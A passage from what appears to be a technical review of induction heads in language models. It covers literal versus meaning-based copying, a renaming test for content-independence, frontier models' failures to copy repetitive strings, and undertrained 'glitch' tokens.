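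The results are more compatible with a role for the looser kind of induction. HAPAX excludes only exact repeats, so a model could still benefit from matching "National" at the start of a line with the same word after a space, which is a different token. A stricter version also excluded pairs of similar tokens, 52.5% of the total. On the standard test, 24 tasks showed a significant difference between this version and the ordinary model, and the ordinary model did better on 17 of them. Without the correct answers in the prompt, the strict version did better on 16 of 26. Its weaker results on the standard test might come from a weaker ability to match similar tokens or from losing more than half of the training signal.

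Function vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and they still mattered for these tasks. All the models were weak, though, with translation accuracies of only 4% to 6%, so larger models might depend on induction in ways these don't.

### Copying words and copying meanings

Some heads copy a word's meaning instead of its exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) compares copying tokens to reading aloud by sounding out the letters, and copying meaning to reading aloud by recognising the whole word. A patient whose brain injury had damaged the ability to sound out letters read "canary" as "parrot", a word with a related meaning.

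To find these heads, they used multi-token words such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A prompt contained random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again. At the last random token, just before "waxwing" should reappear, they saved each head's output and patched it into a run whose first half had different tokens. If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head was probably carrying information about the whole word, since "ax" is two tokens ahead. They call such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the effect on the next token.

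The token induction heads and concept induction heads hardly overlapped. Before copying "windowpane", the token heads attended to its first token, while the concept heads attended to its last, where models tend to gather information about the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues then gave Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, a list of ten words and had it produce a second list. Ablating the concept heads made the model worse at translating words and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Ablating the token heads ruined its ability to copy random tokens but left translation intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since either set of heads was enough to copy them. Two other models behaved similarly, while the results for a fourth, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear.

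With its top 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. For example, it changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8b, copying a short Python program, replaced a loop with an equivalent but more compact expression. Ablating too many heads stopped the copying altogether. These are selected examples, but they show that a model can reproduce a passage's meaning after losing much of its ability to reproduce the exact words.

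Concept heads also have a different role from function vector heads, although the same head ranked first in both categories in each of the two Llama models. Feucht and colleagues took concept heads' outputs from a prompt translating the Spanish for "child" into Italian and patched them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese for "child". Patching function vector heads' outputs between translation prompts changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. Translating a word from the prompt requires information about which word to translate and which language to use, and literal copying supplies neither.

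### Choosing among earlier continuations

Literal copying also doesn't determine which continuation to copy when a token has had several. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times. One induction head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third to all of them about equally. When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, two heads almost stopped attending to that repetition.

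*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* tests this choice more systematically. Suppose a sequence consists of the blocks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" in random order. After "c", the next token is "a" in the second block and "b" in the third, so a head has to account for which block it is in. The experiments used longer blocks of random tokens. Some induction heads in later layers learned over the course of the prompt to attend to continuations from the right kind of block. Others, mostly in earlier layers, attended to right and wrong continuations alike.

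An induction head's choice among the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token depends on earlier heads that pass along information about the preceding tokens. When the researchers ablated one of these earlier heads, which attends one token back, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, but it almost completely lost the ability to pick those from the right block. Ablating all such earlier heads sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while ablating the same number of random heads did much less harm.

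In one English example, a prompt mentions seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then says that, after seeing the Alamo, the writer realised how much they liked "San". One of the later induction heads attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended to both about equally. Matching a longer stretch of text wouldn't favour "Antonio", because the last "San" follows "liked" and neither of the earlier ones does, so the later head has to use information about the Alamo.

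Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found something similar when Mistral-7B, another open model, read novels. He identified 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, and predicted that whatever followed the occurrence they chose would follow again. These predictions matched the model's own more often than predictions from rules that chose an occurrence using the text alone, such as the most recent one. Those rules gave only a little over half of the improvement that the heads gave. A rule that chose the occurrence with the longest matching stretch of text agreed with the heads only about half the time. When the two disagreed and the heads were right, the heads' choice usually shared no preceding tokens with the current position. Oskin didn't ablate these heads, so the result shows how well their attention predicts the model's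 output, but not how much the output depends on them.

### How much literal copying explains

Literal copying probably explains most of the sudden rise in the token-loss difference. When Şahin and colleagues measured the difference only at positions that exact copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden rise and did no better than the HAPAX model. Across all positions, the HAPAX model's score got worse during training, even as the model learned to do few-shot tasks.

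This is good evidence for part of the 2022 hypothesis, but it doesn't show exactly how much in-context learning in a fully trained large model comes from literal copying. The 31.7% of tokens that HAPAX excluded doesn't show this either, because many repeated pairs are common phrases such as "of the", which a model can often predict without looking back. The best causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning still comes from small attention-only models, and Yin and Steinhardt's results suggest that these heads matter less for the token-loss difference as models grow.

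Literal copying explains much less of few-shot learning. It matters when the answer is in the prompt, but when the model has to produce a new answer, function vector heads and heads that copy meanings contribute more. Many of these heads may still match something in the prompt and retrieve something associated with it. If so, this general form of induction explains more of in-context learning than literal copying does, but what the heads retrieve depends on what words mean and on the surrounding text.

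## What "content-independent" means

Literal copying should work the same way whatever the copied words mean, which is presumably why Griffiths and colleagues call it "largely content-independent". But the phrase could describe why copying predicts well, which predictions it makes, or how the model computes them, and a circuit can be content-independent in one of these respects but not another.

### Why a step gives good results

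In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2021), the philosopher Nicholas Shea classifies the steps of a computation by what makes them reliable. He calls a step faithful if true inputs lead to outputs that are true or likely to be true. A step is content-specific if it is faithful "only because of the specific contents represented at input and output". For example, an image classifier labels certain pixel patterns "train" because those patterns usually come from pictures of trains. That connection doesn't show which patterns should be labeled "cherry".

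Shea's main example of a non-content-specific step is the inference "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies". It works just as well for robins. But someone who goes straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" takes a content-specific step, because that step depends on a fact about dogs.

Predicting "Obama" after "Barack" is content-specific because the prediction is good only for those particular names. Predicting "dax" after the second "blick" in "blick dax ... blick" is good because texts tend to repeat themselves, which applies equally to any other pair of tokens. An ideal induction circuit relies only on this repetition, so it is content-independent.

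This doesn't mean that it uses variables. The sparrow inference is about particular things (sparrows, Abe and flying), and Shea contrasts it with a piece of algebra:

- (x − 1)² ≡ x² − 2x + 1, therefore 2x ≡ x² + 1 − (x − 1)²

Here x is a variable, a representation whose content is still to be specified. Both inferences are non-content-specific, but only the algebraic one uses a variable. Shea makes a similar point with a family tree of portraits. The lines stand for descent whoever the people are, yet every portrait shows a particular person. Similarly, an induction head could treat all tokens alike while only comparing the vectors of particular tokens.

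Whether such a circuit follows a rule depends on the definition of a rule. For Shea, a rule is a procedure whose processing doesn't depend on the particular values of its inputs, so an ideal induction circuit follows one. Marcus also requires the rule to be an operation over variables.

Whether an operation counts as content-independent also depends on the level of description. Shea points out that individual units in any network multiply and add in the same way whatever the input, so he applies his distinction to whole patterns of activity. Similarly, every attention head uses the same formula for queries, keys and values, even one that has learned to predict "mind" from "keep" and "in", so the test for a head is whether its learned matrices treat tokens alike.

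### The renaming test

A simple test makes "treats tokens alike" precise. Let p be a permutation of the vocabulary, which gives every token a new name and never gives two tokens the same one. Let f be the operation that turns a prompt x into a prediction. The operation passes if, for every prompt and every permutation:

- f(p(x)) = p(f(x))

An operation is content-independent if renaming the tokens and then predicting gives the same result as predicting and then renaming. For example, an ideal induction circuit continues K Q M K with Q. If K becomes Q, Q becomes M and M becomes K, the prompt turns into Q M K Q, and the circuit continues it with M, the new name for Q. If the prediction is a set of probabilities, each probability moves to the token's new name. Special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, keep their names.

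The test also explains why the ideal match and copy matrices are multiples of the identity matrix. If a matrix stays the same under every renaming, all its diagonal entries must be equal, and so must all its off-diagonal entries. The off-diagonal value adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't change the softmax output. Removing it leaves a multiple of the identity, which distinguishes only "same" from "different".

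D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, built a two-layer circuit that makes this kind of comparison and found much the same structure in simplified transformers they trained. They explain that the symmetry of the training data favours this structure. The process that generated their artificial sequences treated all tokens alike, so renaming the tokens left the learning problem unchanged. Ordinary text has no such symmetry, so training on it is less likely to produce a head that treats every token alike.

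A complete language model fails the renaming test, as it should, because it ought to predict "Obama" after "Barack", but not whatever "Obama" becomes under an arbitrary renaming. The test is useful for a single circuit's contribution, such as its attention scores and the amounts it adds to the logits, but nobody can try every permutation of 50,000 tokens. The random sequences that Olsson and colleagues used are a rough substitute because they test a head on a sample of tokens.

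An operation can pass the renaming test without copying anything. A model that gave every token the same probability would pass. More importantly, so would a lookup table with an entry for every pair of tokens A and B, where each entry gives the output B if B followed A earlier and A has just appeared again. After any renaming, the table still has an entry for the new pair, so it gives the correct renamed answer. If even one entry were missing, the table would fail.

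The full table and the ideal circuit therefore behave identically on these prompts, so telling which one a system uses requires evidence about the causes inside it. Shea's definition doesn't fully distinguish the two. The table is non-content-specific by his definition, because each entry gives a good prediction for the same general reason as all the others. But he also describes non-content-specific computation as applying one procedure to every input, and the table has a separate entry for each pair.

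### Finding a target by content or by location

An induction head finds its target by content, but it is still content-independent if it treats all tokens alike. Content-addressable lookup finds an item by what it contains, such as the position whose previous token was "blick", while location-based lookup finds it by where it is, such as one position back. Either kind of lookup can treat all tokens alike or depend on particular ones.

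| | Treats all tokens alike | Depends on particular tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Finds its target by content | An ideal induction head, which copies whatever followed the current token earlier | A head that looks back from "in" for "keep" and predicts "mind" |
| Finds its target by location | A previous-token head, which copies whatever is one position back | A head that attends one position back and predicts "mind" if it finds "keep" there |

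Trained induction heads match tokens less strictly than the ideal induction head does. Millière and Buckner describe them as attending to whichever earlier token is most similar to the current one according to learned representations.

Finding a target by content is ambiguous when the same content appears more than once. In A B A C A, an ideal induction head splits its attention about evenly between B and C.

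After the sequence A B A C A, a head that passes the renaming test and uses only which token follows which must give B and C equal probability. The sequence A C A B A contains the same neighbouring pairs (AB, BA, AC and CA), so the head makes the same prediction for both sequences. But the second sequence is the first with B and C swapped, so the head must also swap their probabilities. Its prediction can stay the same after the swap only if the two probabilities are equal. To break the tie, the head would need to use positions, a longer stretch of context or a preference for particular tokens, and the last of these would fail the renaming test.

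*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) has separate tasks for copying what followed the first occurrence (B here) and what followed the last (C). Both rules pass the renaming test, so a content-independent circuit could follow either one.

An even split can be correct. D'Angelo and colleagues trained models on random sequences in which the two preceding tokens set the probabilities of the next one. If the same pair of tokens has been followed by both B and C, a good prediction should give some probability to both.

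Their models also gave some weight to partial matches. In the formula they derive, an earlier position's weight is proportional to e^(β × number of matching tokens), where β is a learned strength. With β = 2, the relative weights are 54.6 for two matching tokens, 7.4 for one and 1 for none. Weighting partial matches helps when exact matches are rare, because a similar context still offers some evidence, but a similar context is the wrong place to copy from when the task is exact copying.

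### Copying by matching longer stretches

Matching more tokens usually narrows down where to copy from. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings this way. At each position, the first layer combines the last n tokens (an n-gram) into a single code. The second layer attends to the earlier position with the same code and outputs the token that came next. With n = 1, this is the ordinary induction circuit.

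The construction can fail only if the string contains a repeated n-gram, so its error rate is at most the probability of a repeat. For L tokens drawn at random from an alphabet of D, this probability is less than L²/Dⁿ. With 300 random letters and n = 5, the bound is 90,000 / 11,881,376, or about 0.8%. With only two symbols, the guarantee is useless because there are only 32 five-symbol strings, so any string of 37 or more symbols must contain one of them twice.

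*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) gives an example of the resulting error. A head that matches two tokens at a time has to copy c d e c d f. After it has produced c d e c d, it finds c d at two places in the original. It uses the earlier one and outputs e instead of f.

Jelassi and colleagues looked for the same weakness in transformers with about 160 million parameters, which they trained to copy random strings of letters. They tested one on strings in which a short sequence appeared twice, usually followed by a different letter each time. Repeated sequences of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy began to fall at five. A simple program that matched five letters at a time had similar accuracy. This is good evidence that the model copied by matching about five letters, but it was trained only on copying, not on ordinary text.

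### Repetition in large models

Repetition also causes trouble for far larger models. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports June 2026 tests of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on two tasks. One was to copy strings of 128 to 4,095 characters that used only two symbols. Some strings were about 95% a's and 5% b's. Others were built in steps, each adding a random symbol and then another copy of the string so far, so 0 might become 0 1 0, then 0 1 0 0 0 1 0. The other task was to turn 200 to 500 numbers from a simulated physical signal into a Python list. The numbers repeated every two to ten entries.

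A copy counted as correct only if the whole sequence was right. All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

Longer strings also offer more chances for errors, so Wen and colleagues ran another test with strings that were all 1,000 symbols long. They repeated a block of four to ten symbols until it filled the string, then flipped each symbol with a probability between 2% and 30%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus all copied less accurately when more of the repetition remained.

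*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar contrast for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5. The models copied strings of up to 3,000 random letters almost perfectly, but with long runs of the same letter they sometimes wrote far too much or stopped too early. Asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters. It gave an empty answer for 69 of 250 strings of a single repeated letter, but for none of the 250 random strings.

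When a model copies a string of one repeated letter, the next letter is easy to predict, but the stopping point is not. Suppose a prompt contains 300 b's and an end marker, with each b as a separate token, and an ideal induction head has just helped to copy the 300th b. The head matches every position that follows a b: 299 b's in the original, 299 in the copy and the end marker. The end marker gets only 1/599 of the attention, so the head favours another b. A real tokenizer may reduce the number of tokens without removing the problem. For example, one of OpenAI's tokenizers turns 300 b's into 75 identical tokens of four b's each.

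Both studies turned off or limited step-by-step reasoning for several of the models. More reasoning or newer models might improve the results.

### Copying by position

A model could avoid the ambiguity by tracking how many tokens it has copied and fetching the token at the corresponding position in the original. Most current models use a position scheme called RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so attention can depend on the distance between tokens. But a head can't learn one fixed distance for this task, because the distance from a copied token back to its original depends on the length of the string. It is a little over 100 tokens for a 100-token string and a little over 1,000 for a 1,000-token string.

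Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer with RoPE or a similar position encoding can copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet. A two-layer transformer with RoPE can copy much longer strings by position. The limitation in larger models therefore seems to come from training, since deeper networks can represent a better solution.

Their remedy, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column, with a new row after every line break. If the original and the copy are on separate lines, each token is in the same column as its original or a fixed number of columns away, whatever the length of the string. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter language models with each scheme, then trained them further on copying strings with uneven proportions of two symbols. On the strings that grow by repetition, the 2D-RoPE model copied 100% correctly at about 1,000 tokens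 and 87.3% at about 8,000, compared with 21.6% and none for the RoPE model. The two models did about equally well on common-sense questions. Without line breaks, 2D-RoPE works much like ordinary RoPE, but a variant that learns where rows should begin also did well when another symbol replaced the line break.

Guo and colleagues use position differently. Their first layer attends to a marker at the start of the original or the copy, and rotates the values so that the heads' outputs record the distance from that marker. Four heads record the remainders after dividing this distance by 5, 7, 11 and 13. At a distance of 17, the remainders are 2, 3, 6 and 4, and no other distance below 5,005 gives the same four. The second layer uses these remainders to find the next place in the original. It still matches vectors, but they now represent positions instead of letters.

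They trained small models on strings of up to 2,000 letters, most of which contained long runs. The schemes they tested included Hard-ALiBi, which Jelassi and colleagues used to match n-grams. It limits some heads to the last few tokens and lets others attend anywhere without position information. The table gives the share of strings close to 2,000 letters long that the models copied exactly, averaged over three training runs.

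| Position scheme | Random letters | Long runs of letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, six layers | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| Hard-ALiBi, six layers | 100% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Rotated values, two layers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models with rotated values also copied strings longer than any they had trained on. They exactly copied an average of 98% of random strings between 2,008 and 5,000 letters long. At 5,008 letters, where different positions begin to share the same four remainders, this fell to 0.35%. This sudden drop at the predicted length is strong evidence that the trained models relied on these remainders.

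When Guo and colleagues applied the same rotations to queries and keys instead, the models copied no 2,000-letter string exactly. On strings of one repeated letter, they predicted every letter correctly but never predicted the end. (In all these tests, the models received the correct earlier letters at each step, so one mistake couldn't cause others.)

### How far induction heads explain the failures

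The link to induction heads is still a conjecture for the frontier models, because both studies observed only the models' outputs, and many mechanisms could make repetitive strings hard to copy. The direct evidence comes from small models that Wen and colleagues trained on random two-symbol strings. These models learned to copy such strings perfectly but did poorly on strings with uneven proportions of the two symbols, as one would expect if they were matching local context.

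Wen and colleagues also examined the attention of a two-layer model on a string that it had copied incorrectly. In the last layer, a head attended to the correct position, but also to wrong positions nearby at regular intervals. In the first layer, some attention went to the markers around the string, which could help the model track position, and some followed the pattern expected of matching. They conclude that the model mixed the two methods. This is plausible, but they didn't ablate the heads to test whether the errors depended on them.

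Limited numerical precision could also explain copies that never stop. A computer that keeps three significant digits can count to 1,000 by adding ones, then gets stuck because 1,001 rounds back to 1,000. Guo and colleagues prove that a similar effect limits certain transformers whose only position information is an adjustment to attention scores that stops changing beyond some distance. After enough identical tokens, adding another doesn't change the prediction, so the model can't both finish a long run and stop at the right place. The theorem doesn't cover RoPE, but it shows that endless copying can have causes other than induction heads.

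Copying ability also doesn't always increase with the number of induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports that models with a separate copying component did better on repeated random sequences than ordinary models. On sequences of 128 tokens, they had only four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. Poor copying is therefore weak evidence about how many induction heads a model has or how well they work.

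Failures under repetition also don't show that induction heads are content-specific. An ideal head would have the same difficulty with 300 copies of any letter, so it would still pass the renaming test. Qwen3.5 as a whole failed that test, since it overran when copying 300 b's, stopped early with 300 copies of another letter and returned nothing for a third. The tokenizer may split runs of these letters differently, which could explain the difference even if no head favours particular tokens.

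## How faithfully different tokens are copied

An ideal induction circuit treats every token alike, but a trained one has to work with vectors that have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. Some of those tokens may have appeared billions of times in the training data, and others not at all.

### How much one head can carry

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but each of its attention heads passes information through only 64 dimensions. The rank of a head's copy matrix C, which is the number of independent directions in its output, therefore can't exceed 64. An ideal copier's matrix is a multiple of the identity, possibly with a constant added to every entry, and has a rank of at least 50,256, so no single head in GPT-2 small can pass the renaming test exactly. All 12 heads in a layer together could only reach a rank of 768, the width of the residual stream. A head's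 match matrix M is also limited to a rank of 64.

A head can still give the right token the highest score every time. Suppose each token has a random vector of length 1 in 64 dimensions, and the head scores each token by its dot product with the copied vector. The right token scores 1, while the other tokens' scores have a root mean square of 1/√64, or 0.125. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the highest wrong score will be about 0.49 for a typical token and about 0.66 for the closest pair, both still below 1. Even two dimensions would be enough in principle, with the tokens arranged around a circle, but the right token would then outscore its neighbours by less than one part in 100 million, so the slightest noise would mix them up.

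Random overlap between token vectors in 64 dimensions makes copying only slightly harder. To give the right token a probability of 90%, the head would have to multiply its scores by about 13 if the vectors didn't overlap at all, and by about 14.7 if they were random.

However, trained vectors aren't random. Words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, which is useful for most of what a model does but bad for exact copying. At a scale of 14.7, a token that overlaps with the right one by 0.9 gets almost a quarter of the right one's probability. To copy exactly, a head needs an efficient code that separates tokens with similar vectors. Several heads can also copy together. Four heads that read different directions have 256 dimensions combined, which halves the typical random overlap to about 0.06.

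The match step is easier than the copy step because it only has to distinguish A from the other tokens in the prompt, perhaps a thousand of them, while the copy step has to distinguish B from every other token in the vocabulary. If capacity were the main constraint, copying should depend more on which token is B than on which is A.

### Variation among ordinary tokens

An experiment on a two-layer attention-only model tested this prediction. Each prompt contained ten random tokens, then A and B, then ten more random tokens and a second A. A control version shuffled everything except the final A, so that B almost never followed the first one. With p for the probability of B in the original prompt and q for its probability in the shuffled one, the experiment defined induction strength as:

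- induction strength = log[ p / (1 − p) ] − log[ q / (1 − q) ]

If the pattern raises the probability of B from 0.1% to 50%, the induction strength is about 6.9. Because B appears in both prompts, the measure excludes any boost B gets merely from being in the prompt. It also largely cancels the model's general preference for common tokens.

The experiment covered the first 10,000 tokens in the vocabulary and averaged induction strength over 256 prompts for each token in each role, as A and as B. Induction strength varied greatly between tokens, so the model isn't an ideal copier. But it was fairly high for almost all of them, so the model doesn't copy only a favoured subset. Induction strength also varied about as much with A as with B, so limited capacity in the copy step can't fully explain the variation.

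When B was the token to copy, tokens with output vectors close to B's also became more likely. Their induction strength was about halfway between that of B and that of random tokens. It dropped sharply from B to its nearest neighbour, but only slightly from the nearest neighbour to the fifteenth. Overlapping vectors explain why similar tokens gain at all, but less obviously why the fifteenth gains almost as much as the first. Training may reward this looser copying, because in ordinary text a word related to B is often a reasonable guess where B itself would be.

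These results describe the whole model's output, so they can't show which head or step causes the variation. The first 10,000 tokens are also mostly common, because the usual method of building a vocabulary adds frequent combinations first.

### Rare and undertrained tokens

A prompt of random tokens usually puts familiar tokens into unfamiliar pairs. Rare tokens are a harder test of copying because the model had few training examples from which to learn their vectors. Undertrained tokens, which appeared never or almost never in training, are harder still.

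Undertrained tokens exist because developers often build the vocabulary from a different collection of text than the one they train the model on. A string that is common in the first collection but missing from the second becomes a token that never appears in training. The usual method for building the vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of pieces that occurs together most often. It also keeps the intermediate pieces, so GPT-2's vocabulary contains both "TheNitromeFan", a username, and "TheNitrome", which hardly ever occurs without the "Fan".

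The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", apparently another username. When researchers asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat this string in 2023, it output "distribute". For other such tokens, it produced insults, evasions or unrelated words.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find undertrained tokens automatically. Many models have separate input and output vectors for each token. Training often includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters, so the input vector of a token that never appears can shrink towards zero. In these models, a very short input vector suggests that the token is undertrained. Other models, including GPT-2, use the same vector for input and output. For these, Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused and look for others that point in a similar direction.

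They then took the 2% of tokens they most suspected of being undertrained and tried to get the model to produce each one. One prompt gave 19 examples of a device that repeats its input, with the token as both input and output, and then asked for another repetition. Two other prompts also called for the token. If its probability stayed below 1% on all three, they counted it as undertrained.

"Fishing for Magikarp" reports tokens that models fail to repeat in every model tested, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 XL had 67, while GPT-J, which has the same vocabulary but different training text, had 200. "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed in GPT-J but was not among the confirmed failures in GPT-2. The failure therefore depends on what the model learned about the token rather than on the string itself.

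When nearly the whole vocabulary of one model, OLMo, was tested, only 191 of 49,575 tokens failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 flagged using the vectors. This is good evidence that copying extends to almost every reasonably well-trained token, but the test is lenient. A token that reaches a probability of 2% after 19 examples passes, although an ideal copier would give it nearly 100%.

A stricter test on newer models found many more failures. Tang, Qi and colleagues (*GlitchPatch*, 2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, giving a single instruction and no examples, and accepted only exact matches. About 8% of tokens failed across the ten models, including 6.8% for Qwen3.8-27B, 8.3% for Gemma-4-31B and 9.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of these failures may have little to do with induction, since a model that drops a leading space also fails. But many vocabularies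 contain fragments that models handle badly. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has trouble with "rastructure", a leftover piece of "Infrastructure". Tang and colleagues also cite informal reports of similar trouble in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

### Which step fails

The output layer can block a token even when the model handles it well as an input. Training lowers the logits of tokens that don't come next, so a token that never comes next only has its logit lowered. Land and Bartolo explain that the output vectors of all such tokens drift in a similar direction, which lets the model make all their logits very negative at once. If a token's logit is 10 below its competitors' and an induction head adds 5, the model still won't produce it.

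AI21's Jamba model has a special token that marks the start of a text. The token clearly appeared in training, so the model could learn its input vector, but the model never had to predict the token. In the repetition test, the token's probability never rose above about one in 100 million, most likely because of the output layer.

Copying errors can also come from the input vectors. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the input vectors of glitch tokens tend to cluster together. If two tokens have almost the same vector, the copy step can't distinguish between them.

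Attempts to repair these failures give some evidence of how common they are. Tang and colleagues compared four repair methods on tokens that had failed the repetition task. Their own method replaces the problem token with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, without changing the model.

| What the repair changes | Failures repaired, average of ten models |
|---|---|
| Activity in later feedforward layers | 22.9% |
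| The token's embedding, blended with those of ordinary neighbours | 56.1% |
| The feedforward layers, through a small trained addition | 68.3% |
| The input, respelled with ordinary tokens | 82.2% |

The embedding repair is the most informative about why a token fails. In a model with separate input and output vectors, it changes only the input vector, so each success is evidence that the input vector was at fault. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate vectors, it repaired 59% of the tokens that had failed at least one of three tasks: repeating, spelling and counting characters. Respelling works more often but is weaker evidence about the cause, because it avoids both of the token's vectors by letting the model read and answer with ordinary tokens.

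The match step is harder to assess. In Land and Bartolo's 19-example prompt, an ordinary quotation mark comes just before each copy of the undertrained token. An induction head can match on the quotation mark, so the undertrained token only has to serve as B, the token to be copied. Failures on this prompt therefore probably come from the copy step or the output layer.

When the undertrained token is A, the head has to match on its vector, so it could easily confuse two undertrained tokens with similar vectors. *GlitchProber* (2024) detects problem tokens partly from attention scores in a model's middle layers, which suggests that these tokens disturb attention, though this is evidence about attention in general rather than induction heads.

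A study of GPT-2 small does not establish whether induction heads copy undertrained tokens as well as ordinary ones. When asked in words to repeat a string, the model succeeded 34% of the time with ordinary tokens and 16% with anomalous ones. A simpler task, continuing a sequence that had already repeated several times, relies heavily on induction heads. The model initially appeared to score about 90% on this task with both kinds of token, but the code had mistakenly used ordinary tokens in both versions. After a corrected run, the study's author no longer saw good reason to think that anomalous tokens reduce accuracy less on the simpler task. The study also shows a known induction head following a repeated sequence, but this doesn't establish that the head does so for anomalous tokens. Because GPT-2 uses the same vector for a token's input and output, even a clean result would make it hard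 to separate the two causes.

### Copying over longer distances

Well-trained tokens can also be hard to copy when the original is far away, as *Copy-Paste Language Models* found with repeated random sequences. When the whole prompt was 2,048 tokens long, the ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model with full attention had a loss of 13.8 on the repeated half. Guessing uniformly over its 49,152-token vocabulary would have given 10.8. The model therefore gave the correct token a probability of about one in a million on average, some 20 times lower than uniform guessing, even though it had been trained on texts twice as long. It could do worse than guessing because its predictions are fitted to ordinary text, in which most random tokens are very unlikely.

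The study's alternative adds a copying component after the last layer. The component scores every earlier position much as an attention head does, then gives each position's share of attention directly to the token there. With λ for how much the model relies on copying, the probability of a token v is:

- p(v) = (1 − λ) × ordinary probability of v + λ × total attention on positions that contain v

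This removes the capacity problem from the copy step. The component has direct access to the identity of the token at each position, so it doesn't need to compress the token into 64 dimensions and then recover it. Its copy step treats all tokens identically, as the renaming test requires, although its choice of position still depends on learned vectors. With this component, models that had full attention in at least some layers predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length, despite forming far fewer induction heads.

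The researchers trace much of the benefit to training. The ordinary output layer turns a vector of 2,048 numbers into logits for 49,152 tokens, and the learning signal has to pass back through the same narrow layer. In a smaller model, more than 99% of the signal's size was lost there, while the copying component kept up to 85% at early positions. Three further experiments support this explanation:

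- In a task where each sequence repeats a single symbol, an ordinary model with 135 million parameters reached only 34% accuracy with about half a million possible symbols. With the copying component, it solved the task at every vocabulary size.
- Blocking the component's learning signal from the rest of the model removed about three quarters of the improvement in loss on ordinary text.
- The component gave no improvement in models that read single bytes, which have only 257 possible tokens and so no bottleneck.

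This evidence explains why copying is hard to learn better than it explains why copying gets worse with distance. The output layer is equally narrow whether the original is 50 or 1,000 tokens back, so an output problem alone should affect both cases about equally. A longer prompt gives the match step more positions to distinguish, and it may also require attention over distances that the model has rarely had to cover. The loss on the second half can't separate these causes. It would help to measure how much the induction heads attend to the correct position at each distance, and how much they then add to the correct logit.

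### Limits of performance or of competence

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does in practice. Someone who knows how to multiply may still get the product of two ten-digit numbers wrong. People who think the induction circuit follows a rule can explain its errors in the same way, by arguing that the rule covers every token but that narrow vectors, thinly spread attention and rounding sometimes prevent the circuit from applying it correctly.

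This reply is plausible for some errors. Guo and colleagues proved that certain transformers lose information about the length of a run, and rounding causes this loss. With exact arithmetic, attention in those models could still carry that information, even though the procedure would be the same.

Other limits are harder to separate from the procedure. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that an engineer can add memory to a conventional computer without changing its program, but adding memory to a network means adding units and connections, which makes it a different network. Widening an induction head from 64 to 128 dimensions would require new training, and the new head might work differently. Similarly, the copy-paste models show that a model of this size can learn to copy over long distances, but not that the ordinary models had learned the rule and merely failed to apply it.

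A better test would make the task easier without changing the trained weights. For example, researchers could multiply an induction head's match scores by a constant greater than one, which concentrates its attention on the highest-scoring position. If long-distance errors then disappeared for nearly all tokens, the head must already have ranked the right position first, so its competence exceeded its performance. If its attention concentrated on the wrong position instead, its matching would be at fault.

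The pattern of errors can help distinguish limits of performance from gaps in competence. Performance limits should affect any token more as prompts get longer or contain more similar tokens, while gaps in competence should affect the same tokens even in short, easy prompts. Errors over long distances fit the first pattern fairly well, but undertrained tokens fit the second, since some of them fail even after 19 examples. A lookup table with missing entries would fail in that way too, so a defender of content-independent copying who attributes every failure to performance could excuse the table just as easily.

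Further training can also reveal an ability that a model has but doesn't use. Wen and colleagues further trained the open model Qwen3-8B on copying strings that use only two symbols, but it still made many errors on their copying tests. This suggests it lacked a general procedure for copying by position. Like other failures on repetitive strings, these errors aren't evidence against the induction circuit in particular.

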